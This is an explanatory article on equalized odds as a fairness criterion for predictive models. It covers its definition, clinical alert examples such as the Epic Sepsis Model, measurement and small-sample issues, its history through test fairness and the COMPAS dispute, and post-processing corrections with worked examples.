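# Equalized odds as a fairness criterion in machine learning and in health-care prediction

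## What does equalized odds require of a clinical model?

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for predictive models that sort people into two classes, such as patients who are likely to fall seriously ill and patients who are not. It requires a model to make errors at the same rates in every group being compared. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named and defined the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, using credit scores as their case study. Medical researchers have since adopted it. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness in health-care prediction, includes an example in which it was used to test rapid COVID-19 screening tools for emergency departments. Equalized odds is one of more than two dozen definitions of fairness in that review.

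### A hospital alert and its errors

A deterioration alert warns a hospital's rapid response team about inpatients who may soon need intensive care. Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018) use one as a thought experiment in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*. Their model learns from past patients' records to predict which current patients will need a transfer to intensive care within six hours. That event, as recorded in the data, is the outcome, or label, that the model tries to predict. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. The model gives each patient a risk score, which estimates how likely the outcome is, and the alert fires when the score reaches a decision threshold that the hospital has chosen.

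Real alerts work in much the same way. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, predicts sepsis, a condition in which an infection leads to organ failure. It scores every emergency and admitted patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

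Once the hospital knows how each patient fared, every patient falls into one of four cells. A true positive is a patient whom the alert flagged and who did have the outcome. A false negative had the outcome but no flag. A false positive is a false alarm, and a true negative is a patient who stayed well and whom the alert left alone. Three rates come from these counts:

- true positive rate (sensitivity) = true positives ÷ all patients with the outcome
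- false positive rate (one minus specificity) = false positives ÷ all patients without the outcome
- positive predictive value = true positives ÷ all flagged patients

The true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value have different denominators, and much of the later argument about fairness depends on this. At the University of Michigan, one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, 1,345 of 32,642 hospital encounters involved sepsis. At a threshold score of 14, the model flagged 60% of the encounters with sepsis and 17% of those without. Those rates imply roughly 810 true positives, 540 false negatives, 5,300 false positives and 26,000 true negatives. The positive predictive value was 13%, so about seven of every eight flags were false alarms, even though the model did not flag more than four fifths of the encounters without sepsis.

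Lowering the threshold identifies more of the patients who are ill but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) measures how well the score ranks patients. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.82 at Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland.

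A clinician may want a score to serve as a probability as well as to rank patients. Such a score should also be calibrated. For example, the outcome should occur in 30% of patients with a score of 30%. Calibration within groups means that this holds in each group as well as overall.

The groups are protected groups, defined for example by race, sex or age, and an auditor checks whether the model treats them unfairly. In a thought experiment by Rajkomar and colleagues, the protected group is African American patients, and the model's training data contain too few of them. The alert might then have a lower true positive rate for these patients. Clinical teams that relied on the alert without knowing this would miss more of them as they deteriorated.

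### The definition

Hardt and colleagues state equalized odds as a condition of statistical independence: the prediction must be independent of group membership, given the outcome. Once one knows whether a patient deteriorated, the patient's group carries no further information about whether the alert fired. For an alert that either fires or does not, and for two groups A and B, the condition comes to a pair of equations:

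P(flag | outcome = y, group A) = P(flag | outcome = y, group B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The equation requires the groups to have equal true positive rates when y = 1 (the patient had the outcome) and equal false positive rates when y = 0. Rajkomar and colleagues describe the same criterion as equal sensitivity and specificity, and the textbook chapter calls it separation. Despite its name, the criterion compares probabilities, not odds. It extends to more than two groups, whose rates must all be equal, and to combinations of attributes. For example, *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) compares the four groups formed by crossing two categories of sex with two of race.

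Equalized odds allows an alert to fire more often in one group than in another, provided that the difference comes from how common the outcome is in each group. A perfect predictor, which flags all of the ill patients and none of the well ones, always satisfies it. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a fairness criterion that ruled out perfect prediction would be odd. But an alert that flags every patient also satisfies it, with true and false positive rates of 100% in every group, and so does an alert that never fires. A hospital therefore has to check separately whether the error rates are low enough for the alert to be useful.

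Three other criteria are often discussed alongside equalized odds. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal true positive rates across groups. Demographic parity, which Rajkomar and colleagues call equal allocation, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values across groups.

Comparing true positive rates alone is not enough, because both false negatives and false positives can burden patients. In the COVID-19 example, Gao and colleagues note that a higher false negative rate can leave a group with inadequate monitoring, while a higher false positive rate means disproportionate unnecessary testing. The harm from each error depends on what the flag stands for. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, used records of outpatients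 taking medication for opioid addiction to train models that predicted whether patients would leave treatment early and whether they would stay for more than 180 days. If a clinic used such predictions to decide whom its counselors should call, a false positive for early departure would lead to an unneeded call, but a false positive for long retention might leave a patient who is about to drop out without a call. The textbook chapter describes this kind of reversal as a frequent source of confusion, and an auditor needs to establish what a positive prediction means before interpreting the rates. In the deterioration example, a flag brings help, so the true positive rate is the share of patients in need whom the alert brings to the team's attention.

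An alert that flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of well patients in both group A and group B satisfies equalized odds, even if 100 of the 1,000 patients in group A are ill and 200 of the 1,000 in group B are.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill (outcome occurs) | 100 | 200 |
| Well | 900 | 800 |
| True positives | 80 | 160 |
| False negatives | 20 | 40 |
| False positives | 90 | 80 |
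| True negatives | 810 | 720 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Patients flagged | 170 | 240 |

Equalized odds holds exactly, although the alert flags 170 patients in group A and 240 in group B. The flagged share of a group is the false positive rate plus the base rate times the difference between the true and false positive rates, which here is 10% + 70% × base rate. This share rises with the base rate whenever the alert is better than chance, so demographic parity fails in this example. Predictive parity also fails, because 47% of the flags in group A are correct, compared with 67% in group B.

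Neither equalized odds nor demographic parity implies the other. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the user guide to an open-source Python library, describes equalized odds as stricter, saying that it requires both predictions that are independent of group and equal error rates, but the table is a counterexample.

Equalized odds also does not mean equal accuracy, if accuracy means the share of all patients whom the alert classifies correctly. That share is 89% in group A and 88% in group B. Hardt and colleagues write that their criterion makes accuracy equally high in all groups, which is true when accuracy is measured separately among the ill and among the well. The difference in overall accuracy is slight here and grows with the gap in base rates.

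An 80% true positive rate is also high for an alert of this type. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compares deterioration scores across seven hospital campuses and reports true positive rates of 44% to 52% at the moderate-risk threshold. Lower rates would change the counts in the table but not the reasoning.

### One threshold or the whole score

The table describes an alert at a single threshold, say a score of 30. The two groups' rates might no longer be equal if the hospital raised the threshold to 40 because there were too many alarms. The alert might then catch, for example, 60% of the ill patients in group A and 50% in group B.

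Hardt and colleagues give a stronger version of the criterion, which requires the score itself to be independent of group, given the outcome. A score meets this version exactly when the groups have identical ROC curves, by which they mean that each threshold produces the same true and false positive rates in every group. An alert based on any single threshold then satisfies equalized odds, so the hospital can change the threshold freely.

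"Identical" ROC curves here must give both groups the same true and false positive rates at every threshold, as well as having the same shape. Suppose a score meets the strong version, and 10 points are then added to the score of every patient in group B. The order of patients within group B stays the same, so its ROC curve still lies on top of group A's. But group B now needs a threshold of 40 to get the rates that group A gets at 30. A common threshold of 30 would flag a larger share of both ill and well patients in group B than in group A. Hardt and colleagues call curves of this sort matching. A hospital could still reach equalized odds with matching curves, but only by using a different threshold for each group.

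Published audits often report only AUROC by group. Unequal areas rule out the strong version of equalized odds, because the groups' curves cannot then be identical. For the deterioration score eCARTv5, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports an area of 0.814 for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 0.862 for Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the two groups' curves very likely differ. Equal areas do not establish equalized odds, because curves of different shapes can enclose the same area, and even groups with identical curves can have different error rates at a shared threshold. In their fairness audit of the sepsis model, Wong and colleagues report each subgroup's base rate, spread of scores and AUROC. They found no age, sex, race or ethnic group in which performance was out of line with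 the base rate. These figures do not show whether the alert satisfied equalized odds at the threshold of any of the four health systems.

### Measuring a departure

A real alert is unlikely to have exactly equal true positive rates and false positive rates across groups, so auditors measure how much the rates differ. Fairlearn computes the gap in each rate and, by default, reports the larger gap as the equalized odds difference. With more than two groups, each gap is the highest group rate minus the lowest. The difference ranges from 0, which means that the criterion holds in the data, to 1.

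A second common measure is the average odds difference, which AIF360, a toolkit launched by IBM, computes as

½ × [(FPR in group B − FPR in group A) + (TPR in group B − TPR in group A)],

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and group B is the group that the user has labeled unprivileged. The signs stay in. This makes the measure a reasonable guide to whether the alert fires more readily for one group, and a poor guide to whether the error rates are equal.

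The average odds difference can be zero even when equalized odds fails. If the alert in the 1,000-patient example catches only 70% of the ill in group B, and everything else stays the same, the equalized odds difference is 10 percentage points and the average odds difference is −5. If the false positive rate in group B also rises from 10% to 20%, group B is worse off on both missed patients and false alarms. The equalized odds difference is still 10 points, but the average odds difference is zero because +10 and −10 cancel. AIF360's documentation nonetheless presents a value of 0 as a sign of equality of odds. Yu and colleagues correctly note that a value of 0 means only that the sum of the two rates is the same in both groups, and that equalized odds holds if the gap in true positive rates is also zero.

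Fairlearn can also report the average size of the gaps. Because it ignores their signs, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, but the average can still understate a large gap. For example, a 20-point gap in detection and no gap in false alarms average to 10 points. In a discussion among Fairlearn's developers about adding an averaged measure, one participant objected that a very low false positive rate could "make up" for a very high false negative rate, and recommended computing the two rates separately. This seems better for clinical models, since a missed deterioration and a wasted visit by the response team are rarely equally bad. Somebody also has to choose how large a figure is acceptable, even under the approximate form of fairness that Gao and colleagues describe, which tolerates gaps up to some small amount.

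### Small groups

Hardt and colleagues define the criterion for a whole population. They set sampling error aside because, they argue, the relevant quantities are easy to estimate accurately when groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. Groups and outcomes in hospitals are often unbalanced. A group's true positive rate is calculated only from its patients who have the outcome, and there may be few of them if the group is small or the outcome is rare.

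The uncertainty depends on the number of ill patients in the group. If that number is n and the true rate is p, the standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true rate of 80%, that is about 3 percentage points with 200 ill patients and 9 points with 20. If a hospital's records contain 20 ill patients from a small group and the alert caught 16 of them, the observed rate is 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92% by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, and from 56% to 94% by the more conservative exact method. If the alert caught 160 of 200, the Wilson interval would be 74% to 85%.

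The observed gap in true positive rate between those two groups is zero, but its 95% interval runs from 22 points lower in the small group to 13 points higher. The data are compatible with equalized odds and also with an alert that works much worse for the small group.

Numbers this small are common. MetroHealth contributed 103,818 encounters to the study by Wong and colleagues, the most of any site, but only 1,200 were with Asian patients, and 30 of those involved sepsis. If the alert caught 18 of the 30, matching the hospital's overall sensitivity of 60%, the confidence interval for the true positive rate would run from 42% to 75%. The false positive rate, calculated from the other 1,170 encounters, would be uncertain by only about one percentage point either way. Patients whom the study classed as "other" race had seven sepsis encounters, so each one moves the true positive rate by 14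 percentage points.

Chance also pushes the usual summary measures upward. The equalized odds difference can never be negative, so sampling errors do not cancel out on average. If two groups have 20 ill patients each and a true rate of 80% in both, the gap in their observed true positive rates will average about 10 points. The upward bias grows with the number of groups, because the measure compares the highest and lowest rates among them. The worked example in Fairlearn's guide has only 18 people in three groups, and its equalized odds difference is 1.0, the worst possible value. That result depends on three people. The model flags both people without the outcome in one group, but not the only person without it in another. The guide warns that small subgroups make chance differences hard to tell from real ones, and that an auditor who tests many subgroups will find some that fail by chance.

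Software can show this uncertainty. *Fairmetrics* (2025) describes a package for the statistical language R that prints a confidence interval beside each gap and treats a difference as statistically significant when the interval excludes zero. An interval that includes zero, such as the one from −22 to +13 points, should not be reported as a finding of equal treatment. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) presents a more general approach for measures built on the four cells, using a large-sample approximation and intervals from simulation. The approximation requires a measure that varies smoothly with the cell counts. The gap in a single rate between two groups qualifies, but the larger of two absolute gaps is not smooth where both are zero, which is the case an auditor most wants to test. This is a further reason to report the two gaps separately, each with its own interval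 and the number of patients behind it.

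## Where did the criterion come from?

The idea behind equalized odds is about fifty years old. Testing specialists in the United States worked out versions of it after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, when admission and employment tests were suspected of discriminating by race. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace the debate over those tests and match its definitions of fairness to those machine-learning researchers now use.

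### Fairness in admission tests

Early definitions of fairness concerned prediction errors. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, proposed that a test is biased if it consistently predicts results that are too high or too low for members of some group. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little sign of such bias. On this view, a college acts fairly if it admits everyone whose predicted grade is above the same cutoff. Critics in the early 1970s objected that this definition leaves out false positive and false negative rates, which can differ between groups whose base rates differ.

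In *Bias in Selection*, a research report for the American College Testing Program, Cole proposed equalizing one of these rates, so that applicants who would succeed if selected have the same chance of selection in every group. Cole called this the equal opportunity model. Four decades later, Hardt and colleagues named the same criterion equal opportunity.

In one of Cole's hypothetical cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 college places. A given test score predicts the same performance in both groups, but the minority applicants score one standard deviation lower on average. About 31% of them would succeed if admitted, compared with 50% of the majority applicants. If the college uses a single cutoff, it admits 4.5% of the minority group and 23.9% of the majority group. Among applicants who would succeed, fewer than 15% of the minority group and more than 30% of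 the majority group get a place. Cole's rule lowers the cutoff for the minority group and raises it slightly for the majority. The college then admits 16.4% of minority applicants and 20.9% of majority applicants, and those who would succeed have a 32% chance of admission in either group.

The rule leads to some extra failures among the students the college selects. Cole compared it with a rule that requires the same minimum chance of success from everybody. In the two cases (out of five) with the largest drops, the expected success rate of those selected fell from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%.

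Cole also asked who should suffer when a test predicts badly. If a test predicts performance poorly in one group, the predicted grades of its members stay close to the group's average. Few of them clear a high bar, so they lose places because the test is weak. Under the equal opportunity rule, the college has to select more of them to give the capable ones the same chance as capable applicants from other groups. In Cole's words, this "places the burden of improving prediction on the selecting institution".

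Equalized odds appeared a little later. In 1971 Richard Darlington considered a version for correlations, in which the correlation between group and test score must equal the correlation between group and outcome multiplied by the correlation between score and outcome. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that this matches the modern criterion only when the variables follow a joint normal distribution. In March 1976, in an issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted to test fairness, Petersen and Novick considered requiring both equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, which is equivalent to equalized odds. They did not recommend it, partly because they believed that it could hold only if the groups had equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this reasoning is flawed. The 1,000-patient alert described earlier, for example, meets the criterion with base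 rates of 10% and 20%.

By 1976 the field had a dozen or so definitions, many of them incompatible, and no agreed way to choose among them. Petersen and Novick argued for dropping group parity and maximizing expected utility instead. Work on mathematical definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately afterwards. In 2001, Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing", because nobody had found a statistic that could settle whether a test was fair.

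Adjusting scores by group also drew political opposition. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began ranking each test taker only against members of the same ethnic group, a practice that critics called race-norming. Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

### The COMPAS dispute

The question came back to public attention in May 2016 through COMPAS, a score used in criminal courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported that COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, derives the score from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records, and treats the calculation as proprietary. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

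ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* draws on two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. ProPublica's reporters matched the scores to court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a medium or high score as a flag. They took their method of comparing errors from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army's correctional services. That study had found a similar pattern in another risk score among 532 men in a work-release program.

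The table gives the results for Black and white defendants. The totals, base rates and flagged shares follow from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

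Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. Each error rate differed by about 20 percentage points between the two groups, so COMPAS was far from equalized odds at this threshold. The disparity remained when the reporters counted only high scores as flags, and not medium ones. Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

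Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally likely to be correct for a Black or a white defendant. The bottom row of the table largely supports this, though flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants. The company also argued that the score was equitable because its AUROC was the same in both groups, a claim that *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) quotes. But two groups can have the same AUROC and different error rates, as they did with COMPAS.

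ProPublica and Northpointe mostly agreed on the numbers but measured different things. ProPublica measured how likely a defendant who would not reoffend was to be flagged, which matters most to the person being judged. Northpointe measured how likely a flagged defendant was to reoffend, which is closer to what a judge reading the score wants to know. With base rates of reoffending of 51% and 39% in the two groups, the score looked fair by one measure and unfair by the other. Within months, researchers proved that an imperfect score cannot in general be fair by both measures when base rates differ.

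Some critics outside Northpointe disputed the analysis itself. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, challenged the charge of racial bias. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later showed that the two-year dataset contained too many reoffenders. Correcting this error lowered the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

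This error affects the two sides' evidence differently. Having too many reoffenders in the data makes flags look more reliable than they are, so the true predictive values were probably lower than 63% and 59%. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so the extra reoffenders do not affect it. The false negative rate could have shifted if the extra reoffenders had unusual scores, but Barenstein found little change in either error rate. The gap in error rates that started the dispute therefore remains after the correction.

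### The argument for equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues published their paper in October 2016, five months after the COMPAS story. They wanted a practical method as well as a definition, and their main example was lending. A White House report that year had called for "equal opportunity by design" in areas such as credit scoring, but they thought there was no vetted way to remove discrimination from a learned model. They first rejected two simpler approaches.

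One approach to fairness is to withhold the protected attribute from the model. This fails because other variables often reveal the attribute, a problem called redundant encoding. A model that isn't given a patient's race may still be given the patient's neighborhood, language and insurance, which together can stand in for race. Removing the attribute also doesn't help when a model predicts less accurately for one group because it had little data on that group.

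They argue that demographic parity, the other approach, has two faults. It permits a lender to choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from another, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen unintentionally when there is little training data on the second group. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. In the earlier 1,000-patient example, a perfect alert would flag the 100 ill patients in group A and the 200 in group B, which violates demographic parity. To comply by flagging 150 patients in each group, the hospital would have to add 50 false alarms in group A and ignore 50 ill patients in group B.

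Equalized odds avoids both faults. It also gets easier to meet as a model becomes more accurate, which was a large part of its appeal to Hardt and colleagues.

Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives extends Cole's. A lender who maximizes profit has little reason to study a small group that its score predicts badly. It loses little by refusing most of that group's applicants, so creditworthy people are denied loans because the lender can't identify them. Under equal opportunity, the lender must accept the same share of creditworthy applicants from every group. If it can't tell who they are in the small group, it has to accept more people there, including some who will default, and it bears the loss. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker, who can reduce it by collecting better data or finding better predictors.

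Equalized odds gives a lender a stronger incentive than equal opportunity does to predict well in every group. A lender that must match both error rates can do no better in any group than its score allows in the group it predicts worst, even if that group is tiny. Under equal opportunity, the loss from a badly predicted group is roughly proportional to the group's size, so a lender may decide that improving prediction for a very small group isn't worth the effort.

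This argument is about how a rational lender would respond, and the paper does not test whether lenders actually do. It also depends on the decision maker bearing the loss from inaccurate predictions and being able to improve the model. That fits a lender with its own data better than a hospital that buys an alert from a vendor. The hospital may be unable to retrain the alert, and if the alert becomes less accurate for everyone, patients bear part of the loss.

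### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of each criterion using 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had used in a report to Congress. The scores ranged from 300 to 850, and the data covered four racial groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. A person counted as defaulting if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account over the next 18 to 24 months.

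The researchers imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers at a given score do not default. Lending to a defaulter therefore costs this lender about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. A positive prediction means that the lender expects a person to repay and grants the loan. The true positive rate is thus the share of non-defaulters who qualify for a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters who do.

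They then calculated the most profitable way to lend under five rules.

| Rule | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group has its own most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | Use one threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Accept the same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Accept the same share of non-defaulters and the same share of defaulters in each group | 80.2% |
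| Demographic parity | Accept the same share of each group | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule cost the lender almost no profit, but it did little for fairness as the researchers define it. Among applicants who would have repaid, Black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants. Demographic parity reversed that disadvantage and cost the lender 30% of its profit. Equal opportunity cost it 7%.

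Equalized odds cost 20%, nearly three times as much as equal opportunity, because the scores predicted default more accurately for white applicants than for the other groups. In an invented example, suppose a lender accepts 80% of non-defaulters in each of two groups, and therefore also accepts 20% of defaulters in the well-predicted group and 35% in the other. This satisfies equal opportunity and lets the lender keep the benefit of its more accurate predictions in the first group, but it violates equalized odds because the false positive rates (the shares of defaulters accepted) differ. If the lender cannot accept fewer defaulters in the second group without rejecting more non-defaulters, it must give up some accuracy in the first, in practice by making some decisions there at random.

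The study's best compromise under equalized odds was also more cautious overall, making it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan than under equal opportunity. The extra burden therefore falls on these applicants as well as the lender, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the criterion shifts the burden onto the decision maker.

The ranking of the rules transfers more easily to other settings than the percentages do. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the outcome partly because its higher rate shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly. At the common cutoff score of 620, 18% of people default on at least one account, but only about 2% default on a given new loan. The profit figures also come from one set of scores and one assumption about the cost of each error. In medicine, the loss would be to patients'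 health and would depend on how much harm a missed case and a false alarm each do.

Hardt and colleagues write that satisfying the criterion "should not be considered a conclusive *proof of fairness*", and that violating it does not prove unfairness either. They offer it as a way to find problems that need further investigation. They are cautious partly because the criterion uses only the outcome, the prediction and the group, and they construct two situations that look identical in those terms but seem to call for different moral judgments. The recorded outcome may also be unreliable or biased, and they advise anyone using the criterion to examine that outcome with knowledge of the field.

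### Other versions from the same period

Other researchers reached the criterion at about the same time. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, called unequal error rates "disparate mistreatment". The name follows two terms from American discrimination law. Disparate treatment means that a decision changes with a person's protected attribute, and disparate impact means that the results harm one group more than another. Zafar and colleagues describe Hardt and colleagues' work as concurrent and its notion of fairness as equivalent to their own. They built the requirement into the model's training, so the model can make a decision without data on the person's group.

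Their concept is somewhat broader than equalized odds, because the user chooses which error rates to compare. For pretrial detention, they suggest that equal false positive rates might be enough, since jailing an innocent person may be worse than releasing a guilty one. For loans, they suggest equal false negative rates, so that deserving applicants in one group are not rejected more often than those in another.

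They consider error rates a sensible test of fairness when the data contain a trustworthy record of what was correct, such as whether a pedestrian stopped by the police was carrying a weapon. When the only record is of past decisions that may have been prejudiced, as in hiring, they consider it more suitable to compare selection rates.

Berk and colleagues use the term "conditional procedure accuracy equality" in their review of criminal risk assessment, which amounts to equalized odds when a model has two possible predictions. They contrast it with "conditional use accuracy equality", which requires predictions of failure, such as an arrest on parole, to be equally reliable in every group, and requires the same of predictions of success. ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS corresponds to the first criterion, and Northpointe's defense to the second.

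Zafar and colleagues briefly raise the same choice for medicine. When a positive prediction leads to something costly, such as treatment for a disease, they suggest it may be better to compare the share of positive predictions that are wrong between groups. This would favor predictive parity in some of the clinical settings where researchers later applied equalized odds.

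## How is a model made to satisfy it?

A developer can pursue equalized odds by changing the training data, the training itself, or the decisions based on a finished model's output. Hardt and colleagues used the last approach, called post-processing. It doesn't change the model, so a hospital could in principle apply it to an alert that it bought from a vendor and cannot retrain. To work out the correction, the hospital needs past records of each patient's alert output, outcome and group, but not the clinical data behind the output.

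### Correcting a yes/no alert

If an alert gives only a yes or a no, its performance in one group is a single point on a graph of true positive rate (vertical axis) against false positive rate (horizontal axis). The hospital can move that point by choosing two probabilities for the group: p₁, the chance of flagging a patient the original alert flagged, and p₀, the chance of flagging a patient it did not.

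Setting p₁ to 1 and p₀ to 0 keeps the alert as it is. Setting both to 0 flags nobody and puts the group at the bottom left corner of the graph, and setting both to 1 flags everybody and puts it at the top right. Reversing every decision gives a fourth point. These four points are the corners of a four-sided figure that contains every pair of rates the hospital can achieve for that group from the alert's output.

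Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point, so that point has to lie where their regions overlap. Some part of the regions always overlaps, because flagging nobody and flagging everybody are possible in any group. The hospital wants the point in the overlap that does the least harm. Hardt and colleagues show that for two groups, A and B, finding it is a linear program in four unknowns (p₁ and p₀ for each group):

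minimize, summed over both groups g: c_F × W_g × FPR′_g + c_M × I_g × (1 − TPR′_g)

subject to: FPR′_A = FPR′_B and TPR′_A = TPR′_B, with all four probabilities between 0 and 1

where: FPR′_g = p₁ × FPR_g + p₀ × (1 − FPR_g) and TPR′_g = p₁ × TPR_g + p₀ × (1 − TPR_g), using group g's own p₁ and p₀.

The primes mark the corrected rates. W_g is the share of all patients who are well and in group g, I_g is the share who are ill and in group g, and c_F and c_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Standard software solves a problem of this size almost instantly.

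### A worked example

Suppose an alert has a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 80% in group A, and rates of 20% and 70% in group B. Each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill in group A and 200 in group B. A missed case is considered five times as bad as a false alarm.

The alert has better true and false positive rates in group A, and group B's region lies inside group A's, so the hospital cannot bring B up to A's level using the yes/no output. At these costs, B's present point also has the lowest expected cost in the overlap. The best correction therefore leaves B unchanged and moves A to B's point. Solving 0.1p₁ + 0.9p₀ = 0.2 and 0.8p₁ + 0.2p₀ = 0.7 gives p₁ = 0.843 and p₀ = 0.129. In group A, the hospital cancels 15.7% of the alerts and flags 12.9% of the unflagged patients, choosing both at random.

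| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| Well patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 180 of 900 | 160 of 800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Cost (one false alarm = 1) | 190 | 330 | 460 |

On average, the correction cancels 27 of group A's 170 alerts, and about 13 of those 27 patients are ill. It adds about 107 alerts, fewer than three of them for ill patients. The total loss rises by 22%, with the entire increase in group A, and nobody in group B gets a more accurate alert. Whether worse care for one group can count as fairness is a moral question outside the scope of the linear program.

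Equal opportunity would require a smaller change. The hospital could cancel one in eight of group A's alerts at random and add no new ones. That would equalize the true positive rates at 70% and raise the cost in group A to 229 instead of 330.

### Random decisions at the bedside

A nurse who asks why a deteriorating patient has no alert might learn that the model raised one and a random draw removed it. Another patient with the same chart could keep the alert, and only chance would explain the difference. Staff who know about the draws might start checking the original output or discounting alerts in group A, and either habit would undo the correction.

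The randomness is hard to avoid. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) derived the exact conditions under which a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs, can satisfy equalized odds. The model's decision rule must closely match the way patients' features are distributed in each group, which is rare in real data. If decisions can be random, a useful rule that satisfies equalized odds exists under mild assumptions. But Tang and Zhang warn against relying on such a rule in high-stakes settings, because a criterion defined for groups gives little information about what happens to each individual.

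Random draws cause a problem when a model scores the same patient repeatedly. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, produces a new score every 15 minutes. If a hospital made a new draw each time, a group A patient whose original output stayed at "no" would have a 12.9% chance of a flag at every score, and about a 94% chance of at least one flag within five hours. The equality calculated for single decisions would no longer hold over patients' whole stays. To prevent this, the hospital could draw one random number for each patient and keep it for the whole admission.

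Random draws can also go unnoticed in software. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied ThresholdOptimizer, the post-processing tool in the Fairlearn library, in eight evaluations and got different results from identical runs because the random seed in the tool's prediction step had not been set. Setting the seed made the results repeatable, which helps auditors, but some patients' flags still depend on a random draw.

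A hospital should at least know what share of decisions a correction changes. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes a newer post-processing method that adjusts each group's error rates directly. The paper reports this share as the intervention rate, alongside accuracy and the remaining gaps between groups. In the worked example, the correction changes 13% of the decisions in group A and none in group B.

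### Correcting a score with two thresholds

A risk score contains more information than a yes or a no, and it lets the hospital limit the random draws to some of the patients. Each group can now reach any combination of true and false positive rates between its ROC curve and the diagonal line for random guessing. Randomly mixing thresholds fills in any dents in the curve. Under equalized odds, the best true positive rate available at each false positive rate is that of the group whose curve is lowest there.

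If two groups' curves cross, the hospital can reach the crossing point with one fixed threshold per group and no randomness. But the curves may not cross, or they may cross at a point with far too many misses or false alarms. Then a group with a better curve has to move below that curve, which Hardt and colleagues do with two thresholds. The alert flags every patient above the upper threshold, none below the lower one, and a random share of those in between.

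Suppose that in group A a threshold of 60 gives a false positive rate of 2% and a true positive rate of 55%, and a threshold of 15 gives a false positive rate of 47% and a true positive rate of 92.5%. To match group B's rates of 20% and 70%, the hospital flags everyone in group A who scores above 60, plus a random 40% of those who score between 15 and 60. The false positive rate is then 2% + 0.4 × 45% = 20%, and the true positive rate is 55% + 0.4 × 37.5% = 70%.

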